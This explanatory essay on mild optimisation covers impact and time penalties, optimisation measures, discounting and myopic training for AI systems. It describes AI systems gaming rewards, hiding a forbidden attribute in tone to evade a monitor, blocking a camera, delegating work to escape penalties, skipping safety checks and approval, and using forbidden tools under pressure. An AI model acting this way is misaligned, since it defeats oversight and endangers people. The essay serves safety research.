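One narrow version of the task is impossible, because a penalty that ignores values, and everything that reveals them, can't distinguish outcomes that differ only in how much people care about them. On AXRP, Krakovna recalls an example from Stuart Armstrong in which an agent might knock a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but the spill matters if it is special water that people need. If the two spills are alike in every respect that the penalty measures, it must give both the same score, so it can't permit one and forbid the other.

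An impact penalty that can't distinguish spilling ordinary water from spilling special water can still forbid both, but the system then gives up some usefulness for safety. Suppose the system loses 1 point by walking round a bucket, and one bucket in 1,000 contains special water. If spilling that water deducts 5,000 points, always walking round saves an average of 5 points per bucket, so the caution is worthwhile. If the spill deducts only 500, walking round saves half a point and isn't worth it. Blanket caution therefore makes most sense where the possible harm is very large compared with the value of the task.

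An impact measure may not need to make fine distinctions to avoid catastrophe. Painting a car and seizing control of a country differ so much in scale that a crude measure might separate them, even if it couldn't distinguish a vital file from a worthless one. It is still unknown whether any measure can do this reliably when the system searches for loopholes. Shah's argument gives a reason to doubt it but doesn't prove it impossible.

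A value-neutral limit is less likely to work as the task becomes more ambitious. A limit tight enough to prevent disaster might still allow a system to paint a car, because the intended effect is small. But a cure for cancer would change the lives of millions of people and the finances of every hospital. Arbital's most extreme example is a system used to stop another AI from consuming the galaxy, where success would have a vast impact by almost any measure. For tasks like these, the effects people want may be as large as the ones they fear, so a limit on size alone can't separate them.

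## Penalising optimisation itself

An impact penalty requires designers to decide which changes to the world should count. They could avoid that decision by penalising how hard a system optimises, whatever its effects. The R in U − λR would then be the amount of optimisation. But when Taylor and colleagues posed the problem of mild optimisation in 2016, they didn't know how to measure it. They mentioned two related measures, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's "universal intelligence" score and a measure of influence called empowerment. They knew of nobody who had tried to regularise a system against excessive optimisation. As a possible first step, they suggested penalising displays of high intelligence in a way that leads a system to finish quickly and with little waste, rather than just behave less intelligently.

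### Optimisation in bits

Yudkowsky had already proposed a measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). To use it, rank all the possible outcomes and find the share that are at least as good as the one the system achieved. Then

optimisation in bits = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good).

Suppose a machine can mix 1,024 colours of paint, and a customer prefers pink to all the others. If the machine produces pink, only one outcome in 1,024 is at least as good, which is 10 bits of optimisation. The customer's 32nd choice would be 5 bits. Each further bit halves the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good, so at 20 bits it is about one in a million.

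If some outcomes are more likely than others, the measure uses the probability of doing at least as well without an optimiser, instead of the share. If the machine is loaded to produce pink half the time on its own, pink counts as only 1 bit of optimisation. The same paint can also score differently depending on how the customer ranks the colours. If all colours are equally likely and the customer likes 256 reddish shades equally and best, pink counts as 2 bits. If the customer ranks pink last, it counts as 0 bits.

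It is often unclear what would happen without the optimiser. Suppose a driver takes a passenger to the airport past 20 junctions, each with three ways to go, and only one route leads there. Arriving takes about 32 bits of optimisation relative to a driver who turns at random. But the passenger trusts the driver and expects to arrive, so by the passenger's probabilities the trip involves almost no optimisation. Getting the 32-bit figure requires imagining the world without the driver's skill but otherwise unchanged, and deciding whether the satnav counts as part of the driver.

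*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) similarly argues that whether a system counts as an agent depends partly on where observers draw the line between it and its surroundings, and the paper considers such choices arbitrary. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post by Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, thought finding the right default was essentially the whole problem. For example, getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and anyone who knew the default probability of a taco in each place would already have measured most of the difficulty.

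Even with an agreed default, bits make a poor penalty. Suppose the 1,024 colours are equally likely, with evenly spaced utilities from 1 for the best down to about 0 for the worst, and the designers subtract 0.01 per bit. Pink, the best colour, now totals 0.9. The fifteenth-best colour has the highest total, 0.925, so the system aims for exactly that one. This is just as narrow a selection as choosing the best colour, but it counts as about 6 bits instead of 10. The penalty changes which colour the system aims for, but not how hard it tries to get it. If the ranking covers only colour, the system can also steal the pigment without increasing the penalty.

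### An impossibility result

Counting bits also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default, with utilities of 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees the middle one has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action that leads to the best or the worst with equal probability has an expected utility of only 2 but averages 0.79 bits.

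MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried a variant that replaces the share of outcomes with a share of expected utility, measured from the worst outcome. The best of the three outcomes then scores 0.81 bits. But adding an outcome with a utility of −1,000 raises the score to 1.58 bits, even if that outcome can never happen.

The two researchers then set out what a good measure should do. Let d be the default distribution over outcomes, a the distribution after the system acts, and u a utility function. They wanted a number that depends on all three and has these properties:

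- A tiny change in d, a or u never makes the number jump.
- Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, changes nothing, because utilities have no natural unit or zero point.
- If the action leaves expected utility where it was, the number is zero.
- Higher expected utility always gives a higher number.
- If the system chooses between two actions by tossing a coin, the number is the average of the numbers for the two actions, and likewise for any other odds.

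The only measures with all these properties have the form

(E_a[u] − E_d[u]) / s.

Here E_a[u] and E_d[u] are the expected utilities with and without the action, and s is a positive unit of utility, such as the gap between the best and worst outcomes. So the measure is the gain in expected utility, in different units. It seems impossible to have all these properties and also learn something we couldn't already get from the utility function.

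The proof starts from the coin-toss property, which makes the measure an average of scores for single outcomes. Since higher expected utility always gives a higher average score, the scores rank every gamble as u does. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that two utility functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their unit and zero point. The scores are therefore u in other units, and the requirement that the measure be zero when there is no gain fixes the zero point.

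This result leaves some hope for a good measure, because s might depend on d and u in an interesting way. For a penalty on the system's own objective, though, the choice of s makes no difference. Subtracting λ times the measure from expected utility gives

(1 − λ/s) × E_a[u] + a constant.

No value of λ makes the system mild. It chooses the same plan as it would with no penalty if λ is below s, and the worst plan it can find if λ is above s.

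### Giving up one of the requirements

Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up the coin-toss property. His measure is the smallest disturbance to the default distribution that would achieve at least as much expected utility as the action did:

the lowest KL(d‖a′) among all distributions a′ with E_a′[u] ≥ E_a[u].

For example, suppose a car has a 50% chance of ending up pink by default, and u is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. Raising the chance to 90% takes 0.74 bits, 99% takes 2.33, 99.9% takes 3.98 and 99.99% takes 5.64. Each extra nine takes about 1.7 more bits but adds less utility than the one before. With a penalty of 0.01 per bit, the system would stop at about 99.3%. This would solve one problem with the broomstick that floods the workshop, because the penalty for making success more certain would eventually exceed the gain in utility.

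However, the measure counts the smallest disturbance that *could* have achieved the result, not the disturbance that the system caused. A system that paints the car and one that first takes over the paint factory get the same score if both reach 99%. The designers could instead penalise the full distance between d and a, which would include the takeover but also every other predictable change in the world, however small. They would then face the problem of designing an impact measure again.

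Another option could be to stop tying the measure of optimisation to expected utility. Getting away with an armed robbery may well take more optimisation than getting a menial job, even if the job pays better. For mild optimisation, the difficulty of what a system does seems to matter more than how much it gains. But difficulty depends on who is doing the work. In a comment on his own proposal, Yudkowsky pointed out that a problem one mind can solve with a short program may baffle another.

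### Later measures of goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to measure how goal-directed a system is, a property closely related to optimisation. The score reflects how much better an observer can predict the system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility function, at whatever level of competence fits best, than by assuming that it acts at random. For example, suppose a mouse can go towards a piece of cheese or away from it. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.19. If it always does, it scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the highest possible score with two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure reflects how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident, not whether the mouse does well.

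This measure doesn't depend on the unit or zero point of the utilities, and random behaviour scores zero. Someone still has to supply the utility function, or a set of candidates. Used as a penalty, the measure would push a system towards random choices, much as a KL penalty with a uniform base distribution would. Random choices rarely achieve anything in a large world. The score for one decision also can't exceed the natural logarithm of the number of options, so a choice between two buttons scores at most 0.69, however serious the consequences.

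*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) uses Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that a system is an agent rather than a simple device. The estimate depends on the weight researchers give each possible system before they see any behaviour.

Theorists can also study optimisation without measuring it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) represents a system's optimising power by a number, k. When k is zero, the probabilities of different states of the world stay as they were, and as k grows without limit, probability concentrates on the states the system values most. Conditions like these are enough to prove theorems, but calculating a penalty requires a value of k for a real system, which the conditions don't supply.

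### Counting operations or energy

Designers could instead penalise the number of computing operations a system performs while it works on a task. Engineers already know how to count these operations, and doing so doesn't require information about human values, a ranking of outcomes or a default distribution.

Penalising the number of operations is an unreliable way to limit optimisation, because the same number can produce very different amounts of it. In the example where one plan in 10,000 is disastrous, ten random tries will rarely find a disastrous plan, but ten tries that each build on the last might. The penalty also rewards better search methods, since they achieve more optimisation with each operation.

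A system can also rely on work done earlier. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the chess computer Deep Blue, which its programmers needed to design only once but which has to search afresh in every game. With modern AI systems, much of the searching happens during training. A penalty that applies only after deployment would not count that search, and would encourage developers to train a system until it can find good moves, or clever exploits, with little calculation.

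A penalty on energy would cover physical work as well as computing. It would discourage a system from filling the galaxy with pink cars, which takes a lot of energy by any method. But some of the most consequential actions need very little. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Forcing the switch from an unknown position into a chosen one requires, in principle, only a single photon of waste heat. The theoretical minimum energy for this at room temperature is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Bringing a litre of water to the boil takes roughly 10²⁶ times as much, so an energy penalty would discourage that far more than setting the switch to destroy the world.

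### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much an agent could influence its surroundings, whether or not it does. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a survey of practical safety problems in machine learning, defines it as the highest possible mutual information between an agent's future actions and its future state. Mutual information is how much knowing one thing reveals about another, measured in bits. If actions have predictable results, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can bring about. An agent locked in a small room has little empowerment, but would have more with a key because it could reach more states.

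Researchers usually reward empowerment, because doing so leads agents to explore and pick up keys. The survey considers penalising it instead, so that an agent avoids positions where it could easily do harm. For example, people might not want a cleaning robot to carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it never intends to use the water there.

The survey then explains why the idea doesn't work as it stands. A button that cuts off the electricity to a million homes gives an agent only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can either press it or not. Someone who writes down everything the agent does gives it the maximum empowerment, because the notes depend on every action. If the agent takes 20 actions with ten options each, the notes give it 66 bits. The penalty could also lead an agent to smash a vase so that it no longer has the option of smashing it later.

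Krakovna and colleagues considered penalising only a *loss* of empowerment compared with a baseline, which would discourage the agent from destroying its own options. But they found this would miss some side effects. For instance, a robot that can put a vase on any of eight shelves has 3 bits of empowerment. If it smashes the vase but can then sweep the pieces into any of eight bins, it still has 3 bits.

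### Work handed to people and other machines

Delegation is the most serious problem for a penalty on computing. Suppose a system loses 1 point for every 10¹⁵ operations it performs. Searching for the best plan takes 10¹⁸ operations, so the system would lose 1,000 points. Writing instructions for a rented data centre to do the same search takes 10¹² operations, so it would lose only 0.001 points. The penalty therefore gives the system a reason to use the data centre that it might not otherwise have had, and nothing limits the resulting search.

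The helper can also be human. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* described wealth as a way of outsourcing intelligence, because someone can buy a phone that clever engineers designed instead of designing one. Similarly, a system with a bank account could hire a team of engineers by email, using only a few operations.

Closing this loophole means counting the work of subagents too, and Arbital's version would also count the work of any optimisers that the system knowingly allows to arise as a by-product. A penalty on operations would require metering every computer the system uses and subtracting the operations those computers would have done anyway. The subtraction needs a baseline, which raises the same difficulties as baselines in impact measures. No such meter exists for people's brains, and if the designers did find a way to count human thought, the system would have a reason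 not to ask its supervisors for advice or approval, since their thinking would add to its penalty.

Taylor and colleagues hoped for help from research on a separate problem: how to build systems with no incentive to modify themselves or to outsource computation. Designers could then reduce a system's capabilities until its results were only just good enough, without worrying that it would acquire more. Solving that problem would make a limit on computing much more useful.

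Delegation affects the other quantities too. A meter on the system's own power supply misses the data centre's electricity, and a meter on the whole grid includes everyone else's. An agent's empowerment increases when it gains helpers who follow its instructions, provided the measure covers what they do. But if the agent builds a powerful subagent that ignores all further instructions, the agent's empowerment falls towards zero once the subagent is in control, because nothing the agent does then makes much difference. The penalty would therefore be lowest when the danger was greatest. Elapsed time may be harder to hide by delegating, because the clock keeps running while somebody else does the work.

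## A penalty on time: how it sets a stopping point

On 1 January 2019, Linda Linsefors proposed a penalty on elapsed time in *Optimization Regularization through Time Penalty*, a short post on LessWrong. In her proposal, an AI system maximises

U(T) − λT.

T is the time from the start of the system's work to the moment when its utility, U, is evaluated. U depends only on the state of the world at that moment, and it has an upper and a lower limit. λ is the penalty for each unit of time. The designers set U and λ, but the system chooses T as part of its plan.

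For a system that paints cars, U(T) could be 1 if at least one car is pink at time T and 0 otherwise. Expected utility is then the probability that at least one car is pink at T. Suppose a three-hour plan has a 95% chance of success, and adding a week of repainting and inspection raises that chance to 99.9%. The extra week adds 0.049 to expected utility and 168λ to the penalty. The system therefore chooses the longer plan only if λ is below about 0.0003 per hour.

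### The stopping rule and the upper limit

Let U(T) now stand for the highest expected utility that the system can achieve by time T. If it extends its work from T to T + h, it gains U(T + h) − U(T) and pays λh. The extension is worthwhile only if utility rises by more than λ per unit of time. If the gains shrink steadily, the system should stop when

U′(T) = λ,

where U′(T) is the rate at which utility is rising.

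Suppose that T is in hours, λ is 0.01 and

U(T) = 1 − e^(−T/10).

The first ten hours bring utility to 0.63, and every further ten hours close 63% of the remaining gap to 1. Utility rises at a rate of 0.1e^(−T/10) per hour, which falls to the penalty rate of 0.01 per hour after 10 ln 10 hours, or about 23 hours. The system therefore stops then, with a utility of 0.9 and a total of 0.67 after the penalty of 0.23. Another 23 hours would raise utility by only 0.09, to 0.99, and add 0.23 to the penalty.

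The penalty also sets an upper limit on T. A system that stops immediately pays nothing and gets at least U_min, the lowest possible utility. A plan that lasts until T can't total more than U_max − λT. The system has no reason to choose that plan if its total is below U_min, so

T ≤ T_max = (U_max − U_min)/λ.

In the example, T_max is 100 hours. Designers can calculate this limit from numbers they set themselves, without knowing how fast or capable the system is. To predict that the system will stop after 23 hours, they would also need to know the curve U(T).

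| λ per hour | Stopping time | Utility at that time | T_max |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 hours | 0 | 10 hours |
| 0.05 | 7 hours | 0.5 | 20 hours |
| 0.01 | 23 hours | 0.9 | 100 hours |
| 0.001 | 46 hours | 0.99 | 1,000 hours |
| 0.0001 | 69 hours | 0.999 | 10,000 hours |

On this curve, dividing λ by ten adds 23 hours of work once λ is below 0.01, but it makes the upper limit ten times as long. Designers who want slightly better results therefore have to accept a much weaker guarantee.

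Progress often comes in jumps. Suppose the system has to order paint, which will arrive in 48 hours and give it a 95% chance of success. Until the paint arrives, an extra hour doesn't raise the chance of success, so a system that looked only one hour ahead would give up at once. If the system compares whole plans instead, it calculates a total of 0.95 − 0.48 = 0.47 for ordering the paint and waiting, which is better than zero, so it places the order. If delivery took 120 hours, the total would be −0.25 and the system wouldn't order the paint. The upper limit of 100 hours still applies, because its derivation doesn't assume diminishing returns.

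Engineers use penalties of the same form for efficiency. Q-CTRL's *How to find time-optimal controls*, a software guide for controlling quantum computers, adds a penalty that grows with the duration of a control pulse, in order to find the shortest pulse that still performs the target operation. Trejo, Clempner and Poznyak, in *Proximal constrained optimization approach with time penalization*, study an agent that is penalised for the time it spends deciding how to move to a better position. They prove that their method converges to a single best point under mild assumptions. These examples show that a time penalty is a workable mathematical tool, but they don't test whether it limits the harm from a wrong objective.

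### Why utility needs a limit

Suppose instead that U is the number of pink cars, with no maximum, and a factory paints five cars an hour. With λ = 0.01, every extra hour adds 4.99 to the total, so the system never stops. A λ above 5 would prevent it from starting. If the system can build more factories, its output per hour can keep growing until it exceeds any fixed λ.

Some unbounded utility functions also give a stopping point. If U(T) were ln(1 + T), the system would stop after 99 hours at λ = 0.01. But the designers would have to know in advance that the gains would shrink quickly enough, which is difficult because the system might discover faster methods than they can imagine. With a bounded utility function they don't need to know this, because the penalty eventually exceeds any possible gain.

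The range of U also has to be small relative to λ. If the designers award one point per pink car up to a million cars and leave λ at 0.01, the upper limit is 100 million hours, or more than 11,000 years.

A bound alone doesn't give the system a reason to stop, because it would still do whatever made success slightly more probable. With a penalty of λ per unit of time, the system continues only while each extra unit of time raises the probability of success by more than λ.

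Judging the world at a single time matters for a similar reason. If the system earned 1 point for every hour that a car stayed pink, each hour would add 0.99 after the penalty, so the total would rise forever even though the reward for each hour was limited.

The upper limit also assumes that the system is free to stop immediately, since the derivation compares every longer plan with that option, and that it actually maximises U(T) − λT. Training a model on a time-penalised reward could produce one that pursues a different objective, as Hubinger and colleagues warned about training in general. The limit wouldn't apply to that model's plans.

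### Why the penalty counts physical time

The penalty needs no information about human values, because a clock shows the same time whether a system is helping people or harming them. It also has only one degree of freedom, so designers don't have to choose how to describe the world, which is the choice that makes impact so hard to measure. However, U still has to express what people want from the task.

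Linsefors prefers to penalise physical time rather than clock ticks or computing operations. She suspects, though she calls this only an intuition, that a penalty covering both computation and execution will have fewer loopholes. Under a penalty on physical time, a robot that plans for an hour and paints for two is penalised for three hours. Under a penalty on operations, the robot could repaint the car for years with little penalty if it used a simple program.

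A penalty on physical time also covers work that the system hands to others. Suppose the system emails a painter, who finishes the car three days later. Even if the system used only a few seconds of computing, the penalty counts all 72 hours, which comes to 0.72 at λ = 0.01. The penalty depends on how long the helpers take, not on how many work at once, so the system still has a reason to use faster helpers. If a search would take 2.8 hours on the system's own computer but ten seconds in a rented data centre, renting reduces the penalised time to ten seconds.

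This works only because the same T appears in both parts of the formula. Suppose the penalty counted time only until the system announced that it had finished, but the designers judged the result a month later. The system could spend one minute starting a helper, announce that it had finished, and let the helper work for the rest of the month without adding to the penalty. In Linsefors's formula, the helper's work counts towards U only if it has changed the world by T, and the penalty covers all the time up to T.

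Relativity complicates the definition, since clocks that move differently can disagree about how much time has passed. A clock travelling at 87% of the speed of light records about half as much time as one that stays behind. A system penalised for the time on its own clock could in principle make a round trip at that speed while its helpers worked at home, and be penalised for only about half the time they worked. Readers of Linsefors's post suggested measuring time in a reference frame fixed at the system's starting point. In ordinary cases the system's own clock can't record more time than passes in that frame, so the system never gets more time to think than the penalty counts.

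Another reader suggested penalising the size of a region of space and time around the starting point, instead of time alone. This would also discourage the system from spreading its work across a large area. But the system would then have to choose the region's shape, and it might choose one to its own advantage. A penalty on time alone avoids this choice, and an ordinary clock is enough to measure time for a car-painting robot.

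### A fixed deadline

Designers could set T themselves. A system with a deadline of 23 hours would maximise U at hour 23, so the designers would know exactly when its result counted without limiting U or choosing a value for λ.

Designers seldom know when further work will stop being worthwhile. Linsefors lets the system choose T to suit the task. In the table below, utility is 1 − e^(−T/τ), where τ is larger for slower tasks, and the time penalty uses λ = 0.01.

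| τ | Stopping time with the penalty | Utility with the penalty | Utility at a 23-hour deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4.6 hours | 0.99 | Over 0.9999 |
| 10 hours | 23 hours | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50 hours | 35 hours | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 200 hours | 0 hours | 0 | 0.11 |

On the fastest task, the deadline gives the system another 18 hours to pursue the last 1% of its score. Mild optimisation is supposed to prevent this kind of effort, and the time penalty does. On the slowest task, the penalty leads the system not to start, because even the first hour adds only 0.005. The system with a deadline makes a little progress, which could be useful if people value partial results, or a nuisance if it leaves a half-painted car.

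A deadline has another advantage over a penalty on time, because it gives the system no reason to finish early. Once the system can meet the deadline, saving another hour does not increase its reward.

### Discounting later rewards

Discounting, which is standard in reinforcement learning, also makes delay costly. Applied to the painting system, an exponential discount with a rate of r per hour would have it maximise

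U(T) × e^(−rT).

With U(T) = 1 − e^(−T/10) and r = 0.01, the best stopping time is 10 ln 11, or about 24 hours, which gives a utility of 0.91. The result is almost the same as with the time penalty.

The two rules differ on long tasks. Suppose a plan gives a utility of 1 after 1,000 hours and nothing before that. With the time penalty, its total is −9, so the system declines it. With the discount, the plan is worth about 0.00005, which is still better than doing nothing, so the system will work for all 1,000 hours if it has no better option. Discounting can't make an achievement worth less than doing nothing, so it sets no upper limit like T_max.

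Discounting also fails to stop a system whose utility has no maximum and grows faster than the discount. If self-replicating machines double the number of pink cars every day, that number grows by about 2.9% per hour. A discount of 1% per hour is too small to offset that growth, so waiting always increases the discounted utility.

The shape of the discount affects whether the system will keep to its plan. Exponential discounting is consistent over time, because the relative weight of two dates depends only on the gap between them. Hyperbolic discounting, which describes people's choices better, lacks this property. Suppose a reward t hours away counts 1/(1 + t) times its face value. An agent would then choose 1 point now over 1.5 points in an hour, which are worth 0.75 to it now. If both rewards were ten hours further away, it would prefer the 1.5 points, which would be worth 0.125 to it,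 compared with 0.091 for the 1 point. The agent therefore has a reason to change its own discounting so that its later self doesn't reverse the decision.

A constant penalty per hour avoids this problem. After ten hours, the penalty for those hours is fixed whatever the system does next, and each further hour still adds λ. Unless the system learns something new, it will choose the same stopping time it chose at the beginning.

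### Training that doesn't look ahead

A deadline, a discount and a time penalty all apply to the system's objective. Developers can also use myopic training, which gives the system no reward for outcomes beyond a short horizon and so no incentive to prepare for them.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of this idea developed at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps.

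In ordinary reinforcement learning, training adjusts each action to increase the immediate reward plus the later rewards that follow from it. In MONA, it adjusts each action to increase only

immediate reward + approval.

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer, which might be a person or another model, makes this estimate without seeing the action's real consequences. An agent can therefore learn to take a step whose benefit comes much later, but only if the overseer can see why the step is a good idea.

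The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then code to pass them. It received one reward for writing valid, correct tests and another if its code passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were too easy, such as ones that all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

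In another setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to hide the information in its tone, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed the nationality on the applications, this agent's performance fell sharply, but the MONA agent's did not. The MONA agent achieved roughly the best score possible without knowing the nationality.

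The third setting has its own small time penalty. An agent in a grid earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The researchers wanted the agent to deliver one box, but it can block the camera with a box and then deliver two. Agents that planned far enough ahead did this despite the time penalty. The MONA agent, which optimised only one step at a time, delivered a single box.

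The time penalty failed because the second box was worth 1 point, enough to offset the penalty for 100 extra steps. If the designers had capped the reward at 1 point for any number of boxes, blocking the camera would only have increased the penalty. The result therefore supports putting a tight limit on U. It also shows that a time penalty doesn't prevent an exploit whose reward exceeds the penalty for the time it takes.

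Better approval made the MONA agent more likely to do what the researchers wanted. Even when they added a lot of noise to the approval, they could find a planning horizon that gave good performance without the exploit. The source of the approval mattered more than the noise. In the loan setting, they let a fixed copy of the model finish each task and used the result as approval. The agent then learned to convey nationality to that copy through its tone, and the exploit came back.

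The researchers built these simple settings to include a particular exploit, and the language-model tasks had only two steps. In the programming task, they told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve. The experiments are good evidence that MONA can remove an incentive for multi-step exploits, but weaker evidence about how useful it is in long, realistic tasks.

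MONA doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step. The programming agent could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. MONA also doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid longer exploits, since the agent might have other reasons to pursue them. It can also prevent an agent from learning excellent strategies that people don't understand, such as the move by the Go program AlphaGo that initially baffled expert players. Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems that existed when they published the work, and recommended better monitoring first.

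### Limiting foresight and limiting duration

A time penalty limits how long a system works, whereas myopic training limits how far ahead it plans. If an overseer approves every step, a myopically trained agent might paint cars for a year, because its objective includes no stopping point. A system with a time penalty stops, but until then it can plan as far ahead as it likes. It may use a multi-step exploit that no overseer would understand, as long as the exploit is quick enough.

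A time penalty needs a clock and a value for λ, while MONA needs an overseer who can judge which actions are useful and acceptable. MONA therefore depends on human values at every step and isn't a value-neutral limit, although its information about those values comes from the overseer's judgement and not from the agent's own model of what people want.

Developers can choose a horizon between one step and the whole task. A horizon differs from discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward 50 steps away still counts for about 0.5% of its value, so a large enough reward can influence the agent. With a ten-step horizon, that reward doesn't count directly. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a horizon of several steps still allows some indirect influence, because later rewards affect how the agent will act at the steps within the horizon.

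Many developers are working in the opposite direction. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on language-model agents for long tasks, describes efforts to train them to act well over more steps and to learn from every step. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) found that longer training examples made command-line agents more reliable, but only up to an intermediate length. The study didn't vary how far ahead rewards counted, so it is only indirect evidence about the drawbacks of a short horizon. Still, it gives some reason to expect that developers could stop well short of the longest horizon without losing much reliability.

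## What a time penalty leaves uncontrolled

Designers can compute a time penalty without knowing what people value, but penalising every hour favours quick plans over careful ones. Linsefors claims only a limited benefit. The penalty should mainly keep a system from exploiting errors in its objective too hard, and it does little about side effects that nobody has tried to specify.

### Why the penalty encourages haste

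Suppose a system has two ways to turn a car pink. The careful plan takes 48 hours and is certain to succeed, so U is 1. The destructive plan is to seize a paint factory and override its safety controls, which takes two hours and gives a U of 0.98. Without a time penalty, the careful plan scores higher, by 1 to 0.98. With λ at 0.01 per hour, the destructive plan scores higher, by 0.96 to 0.52. The careful plan stays ahead only if λ is below about 0.0004, and at that level the system can work for up to around 2,300 hours, or more than three months.

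A reader of Linsefors's post gave a more extreme example. A system has to produce a simple device, and the parts would take a few weeks to arrive. Rather than wait, it could take control of nuclear weapons and threaten the world to make everyone at the factory work without a break until they die of exhaustion. Or it might build the device with toxic, self-replicating nanotechnology that has no off switch. If U depends only on whether the device exists, the system loses no points for the harm either method causes.

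A time penalty helps most with systems of limited ability, because extreme plans usually take them longer than ordinary ones. Most systems could buy paint from a shop far sooner than they could seize a factory, so the penalty favours the shop. It becomes less effective as systems improve, because they can carry out extreme plans faster while a delivery from the shop takes as long as before.

The penalty also discourages precautions. Suppose a robot could spend six minutes checking that nobody is standing near its paint sprayer. If U counts only pink cars, the check adds nothing to U, so without a time penalty the robot is indifferent to checking. With λ at 0.01, the check lowers its total by 0.001, so the robot skips it, as it would with any positive λ. Waiting overnight for a supervisor's approval would lower the total by about 0.12.

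Discounting has a similar effect, which *ProCredit* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for agents, calls a "length tax". An extra turn that leaves the state of the task unchanged delays every later reward, so those rewards count for less. In the paper's experiments, discounting shortened the agents' runs at all three levels of difficulty. Discounting penalises turns that leave the state unchanged whether they are wasted or the agent is using them to look before it acts.

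Designers could exempt some time from the penalty. If the first 48 hours were exempt, the careful plan would beat the destructive one by 1 to 0.98, and the upper limit would rise from 100 hours to 148. However, the designers would need to know roughly how long careful work takes, and the system could use all the exempt time to pursue tiny improvements, as it could with a deadline. Designers could also add an impact penalty. To reverse the choice at λ = 0.01, the impact penalty would have to deduct at least 0.44 more from the destructive plan than from the careful one.

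### Language models under deadlines

Tests of current models give some evidence about haste. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 12 language models would use a forbidden tool when they were under pressure to finish a task. Its 979 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (an AI system copying itself or extending its reach). Each scenario is paired with six kinds of pressure, including time pressure, for a total of 5,874 tasks.

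In every scenario, the model has a safe tool and a harmful one. Its instructions state that either tool would complete the task, but they forbid the harmful one and describe the damage it would do. The tools are simulated, and the safe one always returns an error that the model can't fix. The model first has up to 12 turns without pressure. It then receives up to 12 increasingly urgent messages, with up to 12 more turns after each. In the time-pressure version, the deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour.

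The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which a model used the harmful tool at least once.

| Model | Before any pressure | Average for all six kinds of pressure | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 12.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 81.8% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 46.4% |

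When asked whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool, the models answered "no" more than 99% of the time, so ignorance of the rule doesn't explain the results.

The effect of the deadlines themselves is much less clear. Because the safe tool never works, a model can finish the task only by breaking the rule. The figures under pressure also cover up to 156 turns, compared with 12 before any pressure, so the models had many more opportunities to break it. More than 90% of GPT-4o's harmful calls came immediately after a pressure message, which suggests the messages had some effect. But the time-pressure messages also mentioned growing losses and closer monitoring, and came from increasingly senior people. Time pressure was no worse on average than financial pressure (49.0%) or a shortage of resources (48.2%).

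A deadline in a message also differs from a time penalty in the objective, and the newest of these models date from 2025. The study is fair evidence that some models break a safety rule when they are under time pressure and the permitted route fails. To test a time penalty directly, researchers would have to give a model both a slow, safe tool that works and a fast, harmful one, then vary λ.

### Faster systems and wider searches

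The same λ allows a faster system to optimise more. In the earlier example, the system stopped after 23 hours with a utility of 0.9. If it works s times as fast, its utility after T hours is 1 − e^(−sT/10), and with λ at 0.01 it stops when

T = (10/s) ln(10s).

| Speed (s) | Stopping time | Utility | Work done, in hours at the original speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 hours | 0.9 | 23 |
| 10 | 4.6 hours | 0.99 | 46 |
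| 100 | 41 minutes | 0.999 | 69 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.6 seconds | 0.9999999 | 161 |

Each tenfold increase in speed adds another decimal place to the system's score. The system can still work for at most 100 hours, but in that time the fastest one in the table could do work that would take more than 11,000 years at the original speed. A hardware upgrade could therefore make a limit that people intended to be modest extremely loose.

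The penalty also gives a system a reason to seek more computing power. The original system's total is 0.67, while a system ten times as fast gets 0.94. The original system would therefore gain by spending up to about 27 hours on becoming that fast.

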